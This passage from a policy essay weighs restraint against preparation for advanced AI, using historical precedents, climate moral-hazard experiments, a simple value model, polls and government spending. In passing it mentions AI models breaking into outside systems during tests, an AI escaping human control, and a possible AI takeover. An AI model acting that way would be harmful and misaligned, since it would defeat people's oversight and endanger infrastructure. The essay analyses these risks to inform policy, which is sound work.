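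Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens. They remember the weapons that armies built better than the ones armies decided against, and when they do hear of an abandoned technology, they tend to assume it would never have worked. He thinks the record of restraint is better than many people expected at the time, though far from perfect.

### Cases picked for success and technologies of little value

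Neither collection can be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds, because both set out to find examples of it. AI Impacts brainstormed cases and then chose promising ones. A fair estimate would need a list of every dangerous and valuable technology that people seriously tried to stop, including the failures, and nobody has compiled one. The collections are much more useful for refuting the claim that restraint never works, which takes only a few clear counterexamples, than for estimating how likely an AI pause is to succeed.

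Some of the examples may also have little to do with restraint, because the technologies were not very tempting in the first place. Maas's essay suggests that electric cars declined in the early 1900s because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time are a simpler explanation. Supersonic airliners lost money, and nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous.

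AI Impacts considers the biggest reason to doubt its own cases to be that any one decision maker may have stood to gain closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. Society as a whole might gain trillions from cooling the planet, but no single company could collect the money. Faster vaccine trials might have saved many lives without earning the manufacturers much more.

Nuclear weapons are the best example of countries holding back from a valuable technology. Several rich countries with serious enemies could have built them but didn't, although the governments that did build them plainly thought them worth the expense. The countries that held back often got something in exchange, such as an ally's protection or help with civilian nuclear power. This suggests that countries usually need something in return for giving up a valuable technology, and that supporters of restraint have to find a way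 to provide it.

### How far the precedents apply to AI

AI could have great military value, and in that respect the closest precedent is the hydrogen bomb, which both the United States and the Soviet Union built. Dafoe's theory of military and economic competition should also apply most strongly to technologies like AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers some hope that countries without the most advanced AI would accept limits, but if the danger comes from the most advanced systems, the leading powers would have to limit themselves too. The treaty commits its five nuclear members to negotiate towards disarmament, but more than fifty years after it took effect, all five still have nuclear weapons.

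A second difference is profit. Partial progress toward a hydrogen bomb made nobody much money, whereas each improvement in AI brings in customers who help pay for the next. Maas lists the lack of profitable intermediate products among the factors that made past restraint easier, along with control by a single institution and public dislike. He judged in 2022 that AI had little of any of these, though public dislike of AI has grown a lot since then.

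Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who run a company that wants to automate work, take the argument from profit furthest in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that AI agents able to replace workers entirely are bound to come because they will be immensely useful in ways that tools for assisting workers cannot match. In their view, people can choose only whether to speed up this change or wait for others to bring it about.

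The history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, suggests that this argument depends on whether a technology has a good substitute. CFCs were profitable, but starting in 1987 governments agreed to phase them out worldwide because they were destroying the ozone layer. Chemical companies could develop substitutes that did nearly the same job. If AI tools that leave people in charge could provide most of the benefits of more autonomous systems, banning those systems would mean giving up much less and would be more like the CFC ban. Barnett and colleagues assume that no such substitute exists.

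The third difference is that AI can be copied, which makes it harder to contain once it exists. Someone who knows how to enrich uranium still needs a large plant and years of work to do it. A trained AI model is a file, so anyone who steals it can run it if they have enough suitable computers. AI looks more like nuclear technology before a model exists, because training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better if powerful AI continues to need large facilities and equipment that governments can track.

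Inspectors would still have trouble identifying dangerous AI training, because a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one updating a search engine. By contrast, Fermi and Rabi could rely on a hydrogen bomb test being visible from far away, and a half-built nuclear power station is easy to recognise.

An AI agreement might also need to work better than any of these precedents did. The nuclear treaty is a success by most standards, even though four more countries, counting Israel, have nuclear weapons than when it opened for signature. That many failures would be far too many if a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe. If ten countries could build such a system, and each independently had a 95 percent chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all ten would keep to it would be only about 60 percent.

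The precedents support delay more than permanent prevention. *Are technologies inevitable* argues that policy can greatly influence when technologies arrive, in what order and in what form, but that the major ones probably arrive eventually. Teller conceded in 1945 that opponents of the hydrogen bomb might delay it by some years, and he thought this was a reason not to bother. By September 2026, Amodei had come to think, by contrast, that delaying AI by even a year or two was well worthwhile.

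## Whether expecting AI to arrive leads people to prepare

The history of earlier technologies suggests that restraint can delay advanced AI but probably not prevent it for good. If so, societies will also have to prepare for it, and believing that AI is inevitable might help them do that. People who think it is coming have a strong reason to fund safety research, protect power grids and hospitals from attack, and plan for job losses. People who expect to stop it may neglect all three, which would leave them highly vulnerable if it arrived anyway.

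In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue for adaptation, meaning reducing the harm an AI capability does once it has spread. They argue that restricting the capability itself gets harder every year because matching a given model keeps getting cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A rule covering every model above a fixed level of capability would eventually have to cover small firms, and perhaps individuals.

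Bernardi and colleagues illustrate adaptation with the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid. Governments can make attacks harder to attempt by agreeing to track and prosecute cyberterrorists across borders. Grid operators can make attacks less likely to succeed by using AI to find and fix flaws in their own software. Hospitals with backup power, and cities that have practised restarting the grid, would suffer less if an attack succeeded. Bernardi and colleagues want these measures to supplement restrictions on AI.

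In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan treat preparation as the urgent priority. They think restrictions can keep a dangerous capability out of general use for a few months at most, so people need to be ready when such capabilities "inevitably become widely available". Their claim is that capabilities a company already has will spread, which is more modest than claiming that nobody can stop advanced AI.

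Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. For years anyone could download tools that found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders benefited because they used the same tools on their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was less secure, and that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

### How the belief changes the value of each policy

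If advanced AI has a chance q of arriving and would do harm D, preparation that avoids a share e of that harm is worth q × e × D. Restraint that cuts the chance of arrival by a proportion r is worth q × r × D. The table uses D = 100 and e = 0.3, and leaves out the cost of both policies.

| What a person believes | Preparation is worth | Restraint is worth |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a 50% chance of arriving, and restraint would cut that by two-fifths | 15 | 20 |
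| AI is certain to arrive without restraint, which would cut the chance by two-fifths | 30 | 40 |
| AI is certain to arrive whatever anyone does | 30 | 0 |

From the top row to the middle one, expecting AI to arrive doubles the value of both preparation and restraint. The bottom row adds the belief that nobody can stop it, which makes restraint worthless and leaves the value of preparation unchanged.

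The formula also shows why people who are confident they can stop AI might neglect preparation. Suppose they think a treaty would cut the chance of arrival from 50 percent to 5 percent. Once the treaty is in place, preparation seems to be worth only 1.5. If the treaty actually cuts the chance only to 45 percent, preparation is worth 13.5, and they will have prepared far too little.

People can justify preparing for advanced AI without being certain it will arrive, though. If preparation costs 6, it is worthwhile once the chance of arrival exceeds 20 percent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that security policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability is far worse than building the means to test for it too early. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers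 for dislocation* (2026) similarly says that uncertainty about job losses does not excuse failing to help workers now. Persuading people that AI is inevitable should therefore change the choices only of people who think it unlikely or are considering very expensive measures.

### What a delay is worth to people who prepare

A delay can be valuable even if advanced AI is certain to arrive. Suppose two extra years would let societies raise the share of harm they avoid from 0.3 to 0.5. If arrival is certain, the delay is worth 0.2 × 100, or 20, the same as the value of restraint in the top row of the table. If the chance of arrival is 50 percent, the delay is worth 10. So the more certain people are that AI is coming, the more they should want extra time, as long as they think that the date can move and that they will use the time well.

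In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner explains that a task requiring a world-class computing cluster may run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later. She calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer", when governments know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do and can prepare.

Toner opposes indefinite efforts to stop such abilities from spreading, since officials would have to watch more and more people with less and less success. But she supports limited efforts to slow the spread and better forecasts of which dangerous abilities are coming, both of which lengthen the buffer. For example, suppose water companies need 18 months to replace vulnerable control systems, but a new hacking ability will be widely available 12 months after the government learns of it. The water supply would be exposed for six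 months. Learning of the ability three months earlier and delaying its spread by three months would close the gap.

Early warning depends on what companies disclose. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that the time to prepare starts when a company tells the government about a capability, and that when the paper was published, nobody outside the companies could track the AI systems they used internally. The outside evaluators Amodei wants at every leading company could provide some of that warning without slowing anything down.

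How useful a buffer is depends on how long it lasts. Toner's couple of years would be enough to stockpile protective equipment or rebuild a hospital's computer security. The few months that Kapoor and Narayanan expect would be enough to fix flaws in widely used software, but not to replace the ageing machinery in a water plant. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) addresses the pace of AI itself, and describes a deliberate cap on the rate of progress as a plausible way to give societies less to adapt to at once.

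### Whether preparing makes people care less about prevention

Climate researchers have for years studied a similar worry, that people who hear about sea walls or about cooling the planet artificially may feel that cutting emissions matters less. Researchers often call this moral hazard, after the tendency of insured people to take less care.

Survey evidence suggests the opposite. Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2015), in *Hand in Hand*, surveyed two groups of Europeans, 616 and 309 people, and found that those willing to cut emissions were also willing to prepare for a warmer climate. They supported both for similar reasons, such as believing that climate change is real and dangerous. Neither sample was representative, and a correlation cannot rule out that hearing about one policy reduces support for the other.

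Experiments on climate adaptation come closer to testing that. In Britain in 2014, researchers gave 800 adults a text about either cutting emissions or coping with the effects of climate change. Support for policies to cut emissions was no lower among those who read about coping, and among people who had not been very worried about the climate, it was higher. An American experiment with a news article about drought-resistant irrigation also found no sign of moral hazard. The article made political moderates rate climate change as a higher priority, but a follow-up experiment did not reproduce that result.

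Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, is a harder test because it sounds like a replacement for cutting emissions. In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) gave 2,284 Americans texts on three topics to hide the study's purpose. One text varied by group and covered geoengineering, ordinary emissions cuts or racism. Participants could then donate money they had earned in the experiment to climate charities and click on links to climate petitions. Reading about geoengineering had no significant effect on these actions or on support for a carbon tax, and the sample was large enough to rule out a sizeable effect.

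Larger studies have had similar results. *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect* reports an experiment on Facebook with about 340,000 people. Mentioning geoengineering did not change how likely they were to support an environmental charity, except when the message or the messenger was extreme.

In one experiment, having a technical fix available even increased prevention. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, had 120 students play a game in groups of three. In each round, players could invest up to 100 units in preventing a disaster. Groups that could also use a free but imperfect remedy afterwards invested an average of 41 units in prevention, compared with 33 in groups without it. A likely reason is that any player could impose too much of the remedy on the whole group, so the others tried to make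 it less necessary. That would not apply to most preparation for AI, such as installing backup generators in hospitals, because such preparation does not put others at risk.

*Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (Raimi, Maki and colleagues, 2019) is the main exception. It found that Americans' support for cutting emissions fell when they read a highly optimistic description of geoengineering, which suggested that people would not have to do much more about the climate. A more moderate description had no such effect. By analogy, telling people that a city is practising for an AI-enabled blackout should barely weaken support for a pause, but telling them that society can adapt to whatever AI brings might.

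Leaders may worry more than they need to that having a fallback will make people neglect prevention. *New paper on moral hazard and geo-engineering* (Kline, 2022) summarises an experiment in which people did not cut back on prevention when geoengineering was available, but players acting as leaders were reluctant to use it because they expected people to cut back. Campaigners for an AI pause who avoid talking about preparation could be making the same mistake.

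None of these experiments tests whether believing that a danger is certain makes people prepare for it. The closest evidence is about jobs, where forecasts that AI would soon replace many workers did not increase Americans' support for retraining.

### What people say about preparing for AI

Support for preparation is high in 2026, whatever the reason. In a Milken Institute and Harris poll, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to start preparing programmes for displaced workers now (Kornbluh and Rodney, 2026, *Milken-Harris Poll*). Sixty-eight percent felt they were going through the change entirely alone. Eighty-eight percent of business leaders thought companies could not prepare workers on their own and that the country needed a coordinated response.

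Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, and Rodney, who works for the pollster, conclude that these workers do not want to stop the technology, citing the 69 percent who think AI can create more opportunity than it eliminates. But someone can think that and still want a pause, and many other workers say they would stop some AI. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reports that in a January 2026 poll of lower-wage workers, 70 percent said they would halt work on AI that might wipe out many jobs, and 67 percent wanted the government to provide job training.

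At least 37 percent of the workers must have wanted both to stop such AI and to get help with their own jobs. That is at least 53 percent of those who would stop it. This is evidence against the idea that people who want to stop AI neglect preparation, at least when preparation means help of this kind. The same may not be true of campaigners, who have to choose how to spend limited time and money.

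People who study technology also tend to both expect AI and call for preparation. Imagining the Digital Future (2026) surveyed 386 experts, of whom 82 percent thought AI would play a significantly larger role in people's lives within ten years. They urged leaders to make institutions more resilient. However, predicting a larger role for AI is a much weaker claim than predicting advanced AI, and a survey about resilience probably attracted people who already cared about resilience.

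### What governments and companies have paid for

The Milken Institute reports that a strong majority of business leaders personally supported measures to prepare workers, but only a small minority of companies were carrying them out. Forty-one percent of workers had received no help with AI from their employer in the previous year.

In the United States, much of the new money for workers is private. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US, a nonprofit founded by a former Democratic commerce secretary and a former Republican governor, started in June with more than $500 million for education and training. That is roughly $3 for each American worker. The nonprofit began with four states, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

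Congress had mostly produced proposals. In September, Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill that would make the companies benefiting most from AI pay into a federal fund for workers (Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). A month later, Senator Ron Wyden proposed doubling unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, 2026). Wyden's approach suits people who are unsure whether mass layoffs are coming, because the extra benefits would cost little if the layoffs never came.

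Britain committed more public money in October 2026, when the government announced a package worth over £600 million, including £130 million for AI cyber defence, according to Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* also reports an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models before release, and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to guard against biological threats.

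A belief in inevitability probably did not produce this spending. Over the several months before the announcement, AI models had broken into outside systems during tests, which gave ministers a reason to act whether or not anyone could stop AI. The government's stated reason was that Britain would gain the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand attacks. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) shows that the same package also aimed to help British AI companies grow.

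The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes efforts to make societies resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested". Kapoor and Narayanan blame the way governments work. Preparation requires a legislature to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and utilities to change what they do. But an administration acting alone can restrict a company's model, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's in June. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, convincing more officials that AI is coming would achieve little, because most of them already have reason enough to prepare but lack the means.

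### Giving up on preparation too

People who think they cannot influence AI may also decide that preparing for it is pointless. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) reports, for example, that researchers have done very little work on how to respond if an AI system escapes human control, because people assume that nobody could manage such an event.

But for this assumption the paper cites a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who think governments can and should stop AI. They are pessimistic about surviving superintelligence, not about preventing it. So this case supports the claim that people who concentrate on stopping AI neglect preparation more than it supports the same claim about people who believe AI is inevitable.

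The paper replies that some incidents will be manageable, and that preparation can make more of them manageable. Preparation can also make an emergency response less harmful. To stop a rogue AI, a government might have to shut down data centres or communications networks, and it could do that sooner if hospitals, banks and food suppliers could operate without them. Preparing to manage without AI systems for a while also puts a society in a better position to restrict them. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments may face popular opposition to limiting AI as people come to depend on it.

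### Harms that leave no chance to adapt

Societies usually learn to live with a dangerous technology by making mistakes. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes how seat belts, airbags, speed limits and less tolerance of drunk driving reduced road deaths from around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing. These changes took decades, during which many people died. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that some harms from AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control, could be global or irreversible, which would leave no opportunity to learn from the first accident.

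Advocates of adaptation mostly accept this. Toner limits her argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that adaptation would help against an AI takeover. Even for misuse, she is pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. Bernardi and colleagues answer that societies can adapt in advance, as American research agencies did when they paid to strengthen infrastructure before AI became good at finding software flaws.

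The average value of e can hide how much better preparation works against some harms than others. Suppose 40 of the 100 units of harm come from cyberattacks and job losses, and preparation avoids 60 percent of that. The other 60 units come from a takeover, and preparation avoids 10 percent of that. The total avoided is 24 + 6 = 30, which matches the e of 0.3 used above. But 54 of the remaining 70 units come from the takeover, so more of the same kind of preparation would soon have little left that it could prevent. Reducing the harm from a takeover would take restraint or better technical safety research. Someone who thinks a takeover is the main danger therefore has good reason to expect little from retraining schemes and backup generators.

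### Preparation as an excuse for speed

Even if hearing about preparation does not make the public relax, politicians and companies may use preparation to argue against restraint. This happened in the debate over climate change. Wagner's *Geoengineering* recounts that in 2008, while Congress was considering a major climate bill, former House speaker Newt Gingrich wrote an article promoting geoengineering as an alternative to cutting emissions. The bill eventually failed, though it had many other opponents.

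AI companies that pay for retraining could point to it when lawmakers propose a slowdown, whatever their reasons for paying. Experiments on public opinion would miss this. Corry (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, made a similar criticism of an experiment on 2,509 Americans, in which those who read about geoengineering were no less supportive of emissions cuts than the rest. He doubted that public opinion decides whether governments cut emissions.

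*Beyond the Binary* (2026), which is about models that anyone can download, argues that preparing is "not a concession to failure" and must reinforce efforts to govern AI, not replace them. Some people will still use preparation as an excuse to neglect those efforts, but preparation is worthwhile unless that complacency greatly increases the harm. If preparation avoids 30 percent of the harm, complacency would have to increase the harm before preparation by about 43 percent, from 100 to 143, to leave society worse off than if it had not prepared.

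Governments can also make the excuse harder to use by tying the pace of AI releases to preparation. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release their most advanced models in stages to give society time to adapt. A regulator could go further and allow each wider release only after utilities and hospitals had fixed the weaknesses the model could exploit. A company that wanted to move faster would then have a reason to help them.
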